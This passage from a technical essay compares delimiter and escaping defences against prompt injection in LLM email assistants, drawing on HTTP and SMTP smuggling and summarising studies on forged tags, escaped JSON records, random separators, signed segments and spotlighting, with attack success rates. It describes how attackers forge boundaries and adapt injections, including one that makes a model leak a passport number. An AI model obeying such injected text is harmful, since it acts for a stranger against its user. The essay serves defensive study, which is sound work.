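Others on the standards list blamed the proxies. In *HTTP/1.1 Request Smuggling Defense using Cryptographic Message Binding* (2025), Obenour argued that an HTTP/1 proxy is fine only if its developers build it as an independent server and an independent client. Such a proxy would parse each request completely and then write a new one instead of forwarding the attacker's original bytes. HAProxy does something similar by converting all versions of HTTP into one internal form. The vendor's own assessment, in *Sanitizing HTTP/1*, is that almost all HTTP/1 attacks have had no effect on HAProxy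 since it began doing this.

Translation between HTTP versions can also fail. Sorint's *HAProxy HTTP/3 -> HTTP/1 Desync* describes a 2026 flaw that arose when HAProxy translated HTTP/3 into HTTP/1. Kettle considers translating HTTP/2 to HTTP/1.1 more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it adds another statement of length that can conflict with the others.

Binary framing also depends on a program that writes the frames correctly. Nginx, one of the most common web servers, couldn't send HTTP/2 to back servers when Kettle wrote his 2025 paper, but it gained the feature in version 1.29.4. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42926* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, reported that under one configuration an attacker might be able to insert frame headers into that traffic. The format was still unambiguous, but a bug in the encoder could cause data to be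 read as frame headers.

### The dot that ends an email

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, marks the end of a message instead of stating its length. After the command DATA, the sending server transmits the message and then a line containing only a dot. Each line has to end with a carriage return and a line feed, two invisible characters usually written CR and LF, so the complete end mark is CR LF, dot, CR LF.

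An ordinary email can also contain a line with only a dot, so SMTP has an escaping rule called *dot-stuffing*. The sending server adds an extra dot to every line that starts with one, and the receiving server removes it to restore the original. Because a lone dot in the message is sent as two, no text in the message can end it early, whether by accident or by design, as long as both servers agree on what a line is.

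Many mail servers accepted lines that ended with LF alone, although the SMTP standard requires CR followed by LF. Unix systems end lines with LF alone, and Sendmail, an early mail server, began accepting this form decades ago. *SMTP Smuggling* (Venema, 2024) explains that other servers copied Sendmail for compatibility. Wietse Venema wrote Postfix, one of those servers.

Suppose a sending server recognizes only CR LF as a line break, and an email contains a dot after a lone LF. To this server the dot is in the middle of a line, so it doesn't add a second dot. A receiving server that also accepts LF treats the dot as the start of a line and may take it for the end mark. It then reads the rest of the email as SMTP commands, which can introduce a second email. In general, dot-stuffing protects the boundary only if the sender recognizes every line break that the receiver does. If the sender recognizes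 more, the worst result is an extra dot in the text.

Timo Longin of the security company SEC Consult discovered this *SMTP smuggling* in 2023. The attacker can make the second email appear to come from any address at a domain that uses the sending service. The email passes the usual check on whether the sending server may send mail for that domain, because it did come from that server. In an account republished by APNIC (2024), the Asia-Pacific internet registry, Longin estimated that about 1.35 million domains were open to impersonation through GMX and Ionos, two related German providers. Millions more were exposed through Microsoft's Exchange Online.

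Microsoft's service was harder to exploit because it used BDAT where it could. BDAT is an alternative to DATA in which the sender states the message's length in advance, so the receiver doesn't look for an end mark. When the receiving server didn't support BDAT, Microsoft's servers fell back on DATA. In an internet-wide index, about half of the nearly 1.5 million Postfix servers and almost none of the 169,000 Sendmail servers offered BDAT.

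Two standards from 2008 had already forbidden the behaviour for both senders and receivers. One prohibits receiving servers from treating a dot between lone line feeds as the end of a message, "even in the name of improved robustness". The other prohibits CR and LF from appearing separately in a message body. Either rule would have stopped this form of the attack if everyone on that side had obeyed it. This supports Jeffries' view of what compliance can do, but some people still weren't complying fifteen years later.

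Because the flaw lay in a combination of servers, it was unclear who should fix it. GMX repaired its service in about ten days. Microsoft rated the problem moderate because it depended on how the recipient's server behaved, and fixed it by October. Cisco said its email gateway was working as designed. The Postfix developers learned of the attack only when SEC Consult published it in December, days before a holiday, and released their first fix that week.

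### Repairing or rejecting malformed mail

The first Postfix fix rejected messages with lone line feeds. This also affected many legitimate programs that mix line endings, so in January 2024 Venema added a setting called "normalize". With it, Postfix accepts only the standard end-of-message mark but treats a lone line feed elsewhere as an ordinary line break. Venema says the setting stops every form of the attack on recipients at a Postfix server. It was off by default in older versions, so administrators had to know about the problem and switch it on.

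Cisco's gateway also repairs line endings, and this repair created the vulnerability. By default, it changes each lone CR or LF into the standard CRLF pair. Many sending servers pass on a dot between two lone CRs as harmless text, which Cisco's gateway then turns into an end mark. Longin estimated that around 40,000 domains used the cloud version of the gateway and would be exposed if they kept the default. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *SMTP end-of-data uncertainty can be abused to spoof emails and bypass policies* (2024), Cisco still recommended that default as the best compromise between security and interoperability. Sendmail instead made strict line endings the default in its next release.

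Postfix uses a strict rule to decide where the message ends before it repairs the line endings, so the repairs can't change that decision. Cisco repairs the line endings first, so the repairs help determine where the message ends.

Mark Esler of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, later proposed a broader repair, in which mail servers would strip null bytes (invisible characters with the value zero) and then dot-stuff whatever remained. Some servers ignore null bytes, so an end mark with one inside it still ends the message for them. Auerswald (2024), in *New SMTP smuggling attack*, objected that the standard explicitly permits null bytes, that repairing messages had made Cisco's gateway vulnerable, and that rejecting them would be "less insecure". Neither knew how many legitimate emails contain null bytes, which largely determines how disruptive rejection would be.

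Momot and colleagues, in their list of LangSec errors, favor rejecting invalid input. They advise programmers against removing even just the invalid part, because attackers often use correction code to turn harmless text into a malicious payload. Esler's proposal carries this risk, since removing the null byte leaves a working end mark, and safety then depends on the dot-stuffing that follows. If a program has to support a faulty client, Momot and colleagues would rather extend the specification to cover what that client sends, so that reviewers can see what the program accepts.

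In 2019, Kettle preferred that a front server rewrite an ambiguous request into a clear one before forwarding it, because rejecting it would block more legitimate traffic. Kettle advised that a back server reject the request and close the connection, because it can't safely repair a request when the front server has already acted on its own interpretation.

Rejecting an ambiguous message is a safer default than repairing it. Repair can be safe, but only if the program first determines the message's boundaries and the next component can read the output in only one way. A program that deletes or replaces suspicious characters without parsing the message can't guarantee either condition.

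### When the checker and the user of the data are different parsers

In smuggling, two servers place the end of the same message at different points. The same kind of failure occurs when one program checks data and another uses it.

Before a browser trusts a secure website, it checks the site's *certificate*, a file in the X.509 format that contains the site's name. A certificate authority reads the name in the site owner's application, confirms that the applicant controls that site, and signs the certificate. In 2009 Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson demonstrated more than 20 differences in how software libraries parsed X.509 data. With a suitable application, an attacker could get a signed certificate in which the authority read an obscure name but a browser using a different library read the name of a valuable site. The browser would then accept a genuine signature for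 a name the authority had never checked.

Momot and colleagues attribute a related flaw in one library to the lack of a specification for whether null characters in a name had a special meaning. Library developers could correct individual flaws, but certificate authorities and browser makers couldn't easily adopt a single parser because they are separate organizations that choose their own software.

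An Android phone checks the signature on an app package before installing the app. The checking program was written in Java and the installer in C++, and they interpreted the package's ZIP format differently, so attackers could get the phone to verify one set of contents and install another. The flaw, known as Master Key, turned out to be a series of related bugs. Google's eventual fix included using the same parser to handle the package data for both verification and installation.

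### What carries over to prompts

HTTP/2 and BDAT state the length of the data outside the data, so no character inside it can end it and no escaping is necessary. This appears to contradict the LangSec advice against length fields, and request smuggling confirms that a wrong length is dangerous. Although HTTP/1.1 also uses lengths, it can state them in several ways, as text that servers recognize inconsistently, and using a single number in a fixed place avoids most of that problem.

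A chat interface that takes a list of messages resembles HTTP/2, because it keeps the email in a separate field. The chat template then flattens the list into one sequence, much as Cloudflare's network converted requests to HTTP/1.1. The assembler could state in the prompt that the email is 812 tokens long, but that would help only if the receiver counted to 812 and then changed what it did. A server's specification requires it to do this, but a standard language model has no such routine, so this lesson doesn't carry over to prompts for such a model.

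Using one parser worked for Android, though according to Kettle's 2026 work, using one parser for two different formats can cause its own confusion. In an email assistant, a filter can share the model's tokenizer so that both agree on which tokens the email contains, without the model having to follow any specification. But the filter can't share the model's interpretation of those tokens without running the model, and a filter that uses another model is a different parser.

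Developers can also reject some ambiguous input. An assembler can refuse an email that contains its closing delimiter, regardless of how the model would have interpreted it. But to reject all ambiguous input, the developer needs to know what the receiver accepts as a boundary. Models have no specification to start from, and even with mail standards, researchers had to experiment to find end-of-message marks that servers accepted but no standard listed.

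The warning about filters applies to any receiver. Kettle found that many website firewalls blocked the well-known tests for smuggling but left the underlying differences in parsing, so vulnerable sites looked secure. About ten of the flaws he found in 2025 were mostly on sites that used the same cloud firewall. His AI system then produced 30,000 candidates from published standards alone, and a filter that lists bad inputs has to include every one that works. Filtering emails to a language model is harder because an attacker can also vary the wording in any way that the model can still interpret.

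## Tags and delimiters written as ordinary text

Most developers mark off an email with ordinary text, such as a pair of tags, a row of quotation marks or a heading. SMTP's lone dot is also ordinary text, but it works because the standard includes an escaping rule, dot-stuffing. Prompts have no standard escaping rule, so each developer has to decide what should happen when an email contains the delimiter.

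### Fixed tags

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide for its current Claude models, advises developers to put each kind of content, such as instructions or input, in its own XML-style tag. According to the guide, tags help Claude "parse complex prompts unambiguously" and reduce misinterpretation. But its example template places an annual report directly between document tags, with no step to keep the closing tag out of the report's text.

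In 2025, Anthropic wrote that there are no "best" tags that Claude was specifically trained with, and recommended tag names that fit the contents. The tags therefore have no special status, so the model has to judge from context whether a tag came from the developer, and an email can supply misleading context. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, includes a defence with more informative tags, which name the kind of source each piece of text came from, but an attacker who knows the labels can copy them too.

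How much a fixed delimiter helps depends on the model. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, put triple quotation marks around the data in prompts for Llama-7B, a small model from 2023. Their attack text copied the prompt's headings to make it look as if the model had already answered and been given a new task. The attack succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 96% without the quotation marks.

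*AgentSecBench* (2026) classifies delimiters as *prompt annotation*, because they change how the prompt is written but leave the forbidden content where the model can read it. An email assistant has to read the email, so the email may still be able to steer the model even if the tags are perfect.

### Deleting the delimiter from the email

A sanitizer can keep the delimiter out of the data by deleting it from every email, but a single pass isn't enough. Suppose the delimiter is "ab" and the email contains "aabb". The sanitizer deletes the "ab" in the middle, and the remaining letters form a new "ab". For this kind of reason, Momot and colleagues warned against correcting invalid input.

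The front end that Chen and colleagues built, which joins the developer's prompt to the data, therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes:

```
repeat
    before = data
    delete every listed string from data
until data = before
```

The loop always stops, because every pass that changes the data also shortens it. It stops only when a pass finds nothing to delete, so none of the listed strings remain. The loop has to cover the whole list, since deleting one string can complete another. Five of the six strings stand for reserved tokens, which the model is trained to treat as delimiters. The sixth is a pair of hash marks, which Chen and colleagues added because attacks that used it in place of the genuine mark were somewhat effective.

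Deletion also damages harmless emails. An email with Markdown subheadings loses its hash marks, and two different emails can become identical. The boundary stays intact, but the model no longer receives what the sender wrote. Rejecting the email avoids silent changes, but it also blocks senders who quote a delimiter innocently.

The guarantee also covers only the strings on the list. On the undefended Llama-7B, headings with a typo worked in 85% of attacks, nearly as often as exact copies.

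*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, mostly rewrites suspicious text instead of deleting it. Its sanitizer puts a warning marker before any line that starts with a role label. It also inserts an invisible zero-width character before a line of three backticks, so that the line can't close a quoted block. An earlier step strips any zero-width characters that came with the text. If a later program also stripped them, it would remove the protective character and restore the line of backticks. The paper describes complete protection against prompt injection as an open research problem.

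### HTML escaping in prompts

Handlebars is a template program that developers have long used for web pages. The developer writes fixed text with slots, and Handlebars inserts a value into each slot. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications, accepts prompts written as Handlebars templates.

If the developer writes a slot with two braces, Handlebars escapes the value for HTML. For example, it turns an angle bracket into a code that a browser displays as a bracket but doesn't interpret as the start of a tag. With three braces, it inserts the value unchanged. The documentation presents two braces as the safe default, which is right for web pages.

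Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether that default also protects prompts. In the first part of the study, which used no model, Rashidi escaped six sets of marks that developers use to show who is speaking and counted how many kinds of mark came out unchanged.

The survival rate under HTML escaping was 0.00 for Llama 3's marks, XML-style tags, and ChatML, an OpenAI format whose marks contain angle brackets. It was 1.00 for Markdown headings and for the older convention of a speaker's name followed by a colon, because escaping does not change hash marks or colons. Llama 2's format uses both square and angle brackets, and a third of its marks survived.

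The second part used 16 scenarios, including email triage and customer support. In each, the developer's instruction contained a secret, and the attacker controlled the text in a single slot. The injected text told the model either to abandon its task and print a marker, or to reveal the secret. Rashidi combined the two goals with both kinds of slot, the six sets of marks and a control without marks, and ran each combination three times per scenario, for a total of 1,344 attacks per model. Including harmless prompts, there were 5,760 trials across the four models, which cost $1.63 in total.

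GPT-4o mini shows the effect of escaping most clearly, because it was neither immune nor completely helpless. These are its results when the injected text told it to abandon the task:

| Marks in the prompt and the attack | Survival rate under escaping | Attack success, unescaped | Attack success, escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
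| Speaker's name and colon | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping lowered the success rate only where it altered the marks, as expected from the first part of the study. But attacks with XML-style tags still worked 75% of the time after escaping had disabled every tag. This is mostly because escaping removes the forged boundary but leaves the English instruction that follows it. In the control, a bare instruction with no forged marks succeeded about nine times in ten.

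The rows aren't directly comparable, because Rashidi also wrapped the developer's genuine instruction in each row's marks. Each percentage comes from 48 trials, with the same 16 prompts run three times, so the small gaps mean little.

Averaged over all the marks, escaping reduced the success rate of these attacks from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4.1 mini, the drop from 96% to 94% could be due to chance. Attacks on the secret succeeded less often, at most 35% of the time on any model, and escaping made no statistically significant difference. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate rounded to 0% for both goals, with or without escaping. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the choice of slot, and the newer GPT-4.1 mini did worse than GPT-4o mini.

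All the marks reached these models as ordinary text inside a user message. Rashidi expects a wider gap between the two slots in software that turns surviving marks into reserved tokens.

Handlebars escapes text for a browser by default, so it escapes a model's role markers only by chance. Relying on this default repeats the mistake of PHP's "magic quotes". The escaping happens to protect a prompt that uses XML-style tags, because an email can't produce a closing tag once every angle bracket has become an HTML entity. If the prompt uses headings instead, the developer gets no protection and no warning.

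### Escaping that fits the format

A developer can choose a format with its own escaping rule instead of hoping that untrusted text doesn't contain the delimiter. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put third-party text inside a JSON object where possible, instead of joining it into free-form text. JSON encloses each piece of text in double quotation marks and puts a backslash before any double quotation mark inside it, which standard libraries do automatically. Anthropic concludes that an attacker can't close a quotation or a tag to escape into the instructions.

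JSON is unambiguous to a JSON parser, so an email encoded as a JSON string can't end that string early. But a language model reads JSON as text, and nothing forces it to apply the rule that a quotation mark escaped with a backslash doesn't end the string.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model JSON data of the kind that email, calendar and GitHub tools return. One field, which an attacker could control, contained a fake extra record with its quotation marks escaped. A JSON parser would parse the fake record as part of that field's text. Each model then answered a question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases.

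This attack doesn't depend on the model obeying injected instructions. When Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 as an agent without added defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases and forged data in 49.1%. A model can therefore be very good at ignoring instructions in an email and still misjudge where the email ends. In real coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they made a stranger's GitHub comment appear to come from a project maintainer. All three companies acknowledged the reports.

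These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may interpret JSON more accurately. Still, correct escaping only gives a model evidence of where the boundary lies, and other evidence can outweigh it.

Because so many characters can pass for structure, Choi and colleagues tried a sanitizer that strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from every untrusted field. It cut the success rate of attacks on JSON data to 3.0% or less. But accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need those characters. On data from web pages, some models still gave the attacker's answer in up to 26.7% of cases. Choi and colleagues judged the sanitizer impractical.

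### Random tags

Email has used unpredictable delimiters since the 1990s. When a message has several parts, such as text and an attachment, the sending program chooses a boundary string and puts it in the message's header. It then writes a line with that string before each part and after the last one. The standard doesn't allow the string to appear inside any part, and programs usually ensure this by making it long and random.

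The sending program already has the contents when it chooses the string, so it can search them and pick another string if it finds a match. A prompt assembler can do the same. The attacker can't change the email after it arrives, so the assembler can generate a new tag and check that the email doesn't contain it.

Several prompt defences follow part of this recipe. *Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, the method in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), picks a pair of separators at random from a public set of 84 pairs and names the pair in the system prompt. An attacker has a 1 in 84 chance of guessing the pair on a single try, and can fit many guesses in one email. A phishing detector in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) instead puts unpredictable identifiers around the web pages it examines.

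In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the prepared set of separators with new ones for every request. Each separator contains 96 bits of a hash, so an attacker can't realistically guess one. In 100 trials per setting, the success rate of one attack fell from 88% to 38% on Llama-3.3-70B. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

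It isn't clear that unpredictability caused the improvement. By its description, the attack used disguised spelling and an urgent tone and didn't forge a separator, so it didn't depend on guessing one. The new separators also look different from the old ones, with the words "BEGIN" and "END" in them, and may simply have been clearer to Llama. 38% of the attacks still succeeded, even though the boundary was practically impossible to forge.

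When an attack asked the model to repeat its separators, the model always did so. Dorzhiev and Liu point out that a leaked separator is useless to the attacker if each request gets a new one. A separator from a fixed set stays valid after it leaks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a more revealing test in *FATH*. They put random strings around the untrusted text, then designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew the method but not the strings. The attacker made up other random strings. A mail program would ignore these, since it looks only for the string in the header. GPT-3.5 followed the injected instruction in 69%, 100% and 96% of cases for three kinds of task. With no defence, the strongest standard attack had succeeded in 61%, 70% and 84%. The attacks weren't identical, but the defence may have helped the attacker by teaching the model that random strings mark boundaries.

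Their own system adds a check on the output. It uses a keyed hash to generate five secret tags, two for the input and three for the reply. The model must put its answer to the user inside one tag and anything else inside another. An ordinary program then searches the reply for the first tag and passes on only the text within it. The adaptive attack's success rate fell to 0% on GPT-3.5 but remained between 26% and 34% on the smaller Llama 3 8B.

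The program verifies the reply's format by comparing the tag exactly, but it can't check whose question the model answered. An injected instruction only has to get the model to put the wrong answer where the program expects the right one. Wang and colleagues also tested the system on GPT-3.5 with one part removed at a time. Without the secret tags, the adaptive attack succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases. Without the detailed instructions on how to sort the answers, it succeeded in 34% to 56%, so the instructions contributed more than the secrecy. Ratings of answer quality also fell by about 1 to 1.6 points out of 10.

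Choi and colleagues separated secrecy from other effects more directly by adding a random six-character code to data labels and testing attackers who had guessed the code correctly, incorrectly or not at all. On web pages, where the code replaced each button's number, no attack worked without the right code and 60% to 100% worked with it, so secrecy clearly protected the models. On JSON data, at most 3% of attacks succeeded even with the right code, so something else must have helped, perhaps the added instruction to trust only fields with the correct code.

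In the agent tests, random codes reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake entry to a list, such as an extra bank transaction. The agent included the entry in the total even though its code was wrong and the prompt contained the information needed to reject it.

### Signed segments

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) proposes labels that nobody can forge. The application divides the prompt into segments and wraps each in an XML-style tag called a *fence*. The fence marks the segment as instructions or content and as trusted or untrusted, and can also record where the segment came from and when. In the email assistant, the application would mark the developer's instruction as trusted and the email as untrusted.

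The application then computes a hash of the content and these details, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. Changing a single character of the segment or its label invalidates the signature.

A separate program, the *security gateway*, checks every signature before the prompt goes to the model, and rejects the whole prompt if any check fails. This follows the LangSec advice to check the whole input before processing any of it. If an email contains a forged closing tag followed by a new "trusted" segment, the gateway finds that the segment's signature doesn't match. Peh tested one such forgery, and the gateway rejected it.

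The model never checks a signature. Checking one requires hashing the exact bytes of the segment and doing exact arithmetic on very large numbers, whereas a model reading a prompt predicts likely text. A genuine signature looks like 88 random characters, and the model can't distinguish it from 88 other characters of the same kind. Telling the model that a segment is signed only adds another claim it can't verify. A model with tools could call a program to check the signature, but then the program would be the verifier.

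Peh recognizes this and assigns all verification to the gateway, which may remove the signatures before passing the prompt on. The model then receives a prompt with ordinary tags and instructions about what they mean.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurant reviews, half of which contained a false end mark and a request for a rating of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 injections (86.7%) succeeded, compared with none of 300 with fences. But the fenced prompts also began with a list of security rules prohibiting the model from following instructions in untrusted segments. Peh didn't test those rules with unsigned tags or without tags.

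The signatures can't have caused the improvement, because the model couldn't check them and none of the injected notes contained a forged fence. It must have come from the rules and the tags together. Yang and colleagues found that a one-sentence rule of this kind nearly eliminated successful injections on some models, so the rules may account for most of the effect. If the trials were independent, no successes in 300 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, and that bound applies only to these attacks. Peh describes the results as a proof of concept.

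Signatures are most useful when a segment passes through several programs or sits in a database before it reaches the prompt, because the gateway can then detect a label that someone altered along the way. If a single trusted program receives the email and writes the prompt, correct escaping protects the boundary just as well and is simpler. Signing also needs an unambiguous format. The published formula joins the content and its label directly before hashing them, as the toy assembler joined instructions and data, so an implementation must ensure that each hashed string can come from only one pair of content and label.

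### Which conditions text can meet

| Design | Unambiguous | Unforgeable | Read alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tags alone | Only if no email contains the tag | No | Not guaranteed |
| Fixed tags with repeated deletion | Yes, but the email may change | Yes, for the exact tags on the list | Not by the model, which may accept near copies |
| Fixed tags or JSON with matching escaping | Yes | Yes | By ordinary parsers, but not reliably by the model |
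| A fresh random tag for each prompt | Yes, if the assembler checks that the email lacks it | Yes | By ordinary parsers, but not reliably by the model |
| Signed segments | Yes, if the gateway's format is | Yes, at the gateway | Only the gateway checks the signature |

Ordinary programming can therefore meet the first two conditions with little delay. In Dorzhiev and Liu's measurements, generating fresh separators added 2.7 microseconds per request. A developer who checks each fresh tag against the email no longer has to predict whether attackers will write that exact tag.

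The third condition fails in every row because a model responds to resemblance, whereas a mail program checks whether two strings are equal. A made-up random string can therefore work as well as the genuine one, and an escaped quotation mark can work like a bare one. Making the tag longer or signing it doesn't change how the model compares it with an imitation. Both the genuine tag and the imitation are ordinary text, so something else has to distinguish them, such as marks spread through the whole email or tokens that no email can produce.

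## Spotlighting by marking or encoding the untrusted text

A pair of tags marks only two points in a prompt, and a long email between them can contain thousands of tokens. *Spotlighting*, a family of techniques from Microsoft, is meant to make the whole email look different from the developer's instructions. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) described three forms: delimiting, datamarking and encoding. In each form, the developer uses the system message to explain what the untrusted text will look like and to tell the model not to follow any instructions in it.

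Suppose the whole email is "The meeting is at noon."

| Form | What the assembler does | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiting | Puts a mark before and after the text | `<<The meeting is at noon.>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a mark | `The^meeting^is^at^noon.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the whole text, here in base64 | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=` |

Base64 encodes arbitrary data so that it can pass through systems that handle only plain text, and mail programs still use it for attachments. It converts every three bytes into four characters from a set of 64, made up of letters, digits, "+" and "/". If the last group has fewer than three bytes, equals signs pad the output. The 23 characters of the example become 32. Large models can usually read base64 without a separate decoding program, and Hines and colleagues relied on this.

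### The original experiments

Hines and colleagues tested three OpenAI models that were current in 2023: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely, so a summary that mentioned the keyword in passing counted as a failure.

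When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized these documents without a defence, the attack succeeded in roughly 50% to 60% of cases. A warning in the system message made almost no difference, and adding delimiters to the warning cut the rate by about half. The other two forms did much better:

| Task | Model | Attack success with datamarking | Attack success with encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1% | 0.0% |
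| Summarizing | text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | – |
| Answering questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Answering questions | GPT-4 | 1.0% | – |
| Answering questions | text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | – |

They also measured how spotlighting affected performance on ordinary tasks, using four standard benchmarks that included answering questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores. Encoding had little effect on most of GPT-4's scores but greatly lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and the models sometimes made decoding mistakes or invented content. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting and, because of these results, recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

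The encoding results in the table come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that was bad at reading encoded text. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the model failing to understand the instructions in the emails.

The attacks were also all variations on one crude idea. In a side experiment, Hines and colleagues put a few examples of ignored attacks in the system message, without marking the untrusted text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate fell below 5%. They distrusted this result because the examples resembled the test attacks. They thought spotlighting would generalize better because it addressed the structure of the problem, but their experiments didn't test this.

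### Finding the end of the text

Delimiting is the method of fixed or random tags from the previous section, and it has the same weaknesses.

Datamarking is ambiguous if the email can already contain the mark. "noon^sharp" and "noon sharp" both become "noon^sharp", so no program could recover the original. Hines and colleagues suggested using U+E000, a character that Unicode reserves for private use, and said it was guaranteed not to occur in input text. A stranger can still put it in an email, so the protection comes from their additional advice to remove any copies before marking the text. One pass is enough because deleting a single character can't create a new copy of it, whereas deleting the delimiter "ab" can bring together an "a" and a "b" that form another.

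They also suggested using a new random mark for each request, because they assumed the system message would eventually leak. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possible marks.

Knowing the mark helps an attacker less with datamarking than with delimiters. An attacker can forge a delimiter by adding marks, but adding carets to a datamarked email leaves the rest of the text as heavily marked as before. To pass for the developer, the attacker would need text *without* marks. Hines and colleagues noticed that their simple version allows this because it only puts marks where there were spaces, so even a harmless email that says "Yes." arrives unmarked. They recommended inserting marks at random positions between tokens, because any text can be divided into tokens.

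Encoding has the cleanest boundary. A program can find the end of base64 text by reading until the first character outside the base64 character set, so the frame is a regular language. Whatever the sender types, the encoded email contains no spaces, quotation marks or angle brackets. It therefore can't contain a closing tag that uses any of these, and the assembler doesn't have to delete or escape anything. Two different emails never produce the same encoded text, and decoding restores every character, including the line breaks that datamarking loses.

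Hines and colleagues wrongly call base64 a "one-way transformation". Anyone can decode it, but its small character set protects the boundary. ROT13, by contrast, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet and leaves spaces and punctuation alone, so a closing tag keeps its angle brackets. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so a sender could write an email in ROT13 and the assembler would turn it into plain English. Hines and colleagues rejected ROT13 for this reason, but Microsoft (2025) still gave it as an example of a suitable encoding in an article on its defences.

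Base64 encoding makes the end of the untrusted text unambiguous and unforgeable, so every ordinary program will find it in the same place. A mail program also decodes base64 attachments, but it first determines where the attachment ends, and nothing in the decoded file can change that decision. A language model has no separate step for finding the end. To summarize an encoded email, it has to work out what the email means, and it then has the same sentences as before, including any instructions. Nothing in the design ensures that the model still treats those sentences as untrusted. If it writes out the decoded email before summarizing it, the text appears in plain English in the model's own turn.

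### Why would marking help at all?

Hines and colleagues wrote that they lacked "a clear understanding of why spotlighting actually helps". They based their best guess on an analogy with the telephone network. Early networks sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices, and the two sometimes interfered. Engineers moved the signals to other frequencies, which stopped the accidental interference, but people who could reproduce the tones could still make free calls. The lasting solution was to send control signals over a separate channel. Hines and colleagues compared spotlighting to the change of frequency. It may move the untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations, but it doesn't provide a separate channel, and they saw no straightforward way to add one to existing models.

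On this account, spotlighting works because the model can tell which text is the stranger's. A study at Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, inserted a special control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and added a warning to the system message. With a caret standing in for the token, the example becomes:

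```
The meet^ing is a^t noon.
```

A tokenizer would normally turn "meeting" into one token. With a mark in the middle, the model receives "meet" and "ing" as separate pieces with the mark between them. Shi and colleagues varied the settings of the defence and found that it worked "primarily by interrupting the tokenization" of the attack text. The broken-up instructions were less likely to affect the model, but the email was still readable enough to summarize.

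In Chinese and Japanese, a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word, so a mark after every eighth character leaves most words intact. They therefore expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in those languages, even if the user's own data are in English. The defence also roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted part of the prompt.

Their appendix on spotlighting gives no figures for the tokenization finding, which concerns one company's models and one way of placing marks. But the original experiments can't rule out the same effect in the other forms of spotlighting. In the tokenizers of OpenAI's models, the token for a word usually includes the space before it, so replacing spaces with carets changes the tokens for nearly every word in the email, and encoding the email in Base64 changes all of them. Hines and colleagues tested a warning without marks,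 but they didn't report a test of marks without an explanation, which would have shown how much disrupting the tokens achieves by itself.

The two explanations have different consequences for an attacker. If the model recognizes marked text as coming from an untrusted source, rewording an instruction shouldn't help, because the new wording is marked too. If the marks work by breaking up particular phrases, an attacker only needs to find wording that still works when marked. In that case the marks aren't functioning as a boundary, since they would work just as well on a model that couldn't detect where the email ended.

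### Attacks that take the marks into account

Shi and colleagues tested spotlighting on Gemini 2.0 with three automated methods of writing attacks. In the test, a calendar entry from a stranger contained an instruction to copy the user's passport number into the event's description. They first used attacks the methods had developed against an undefended model, then adaptive attacks that the same methods developed with spotlighting switched on.

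| Method of writing the attack | No defence | Spotlighting, existing attacks | Spotlighting, adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Spotlighting therefore stopped most existing attacks from two of the methods, but much of that protection was lost against adaptive attacks. TAP needed 1,080 model queries to reach its adaptive result.

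These figures fit the tokenization explanation fairly well. Beam Search appends a string of seemingly random tokens, whose effect probably depends on the model receiving exactly those tokens, and its existing attacks lost the most effectiveness. TAP writes ordinary persuasive English, and most of its attacks still worked without adaptation. Actor Critic is an exception, because it also writes ordinary English but its success rate fell to 18%.

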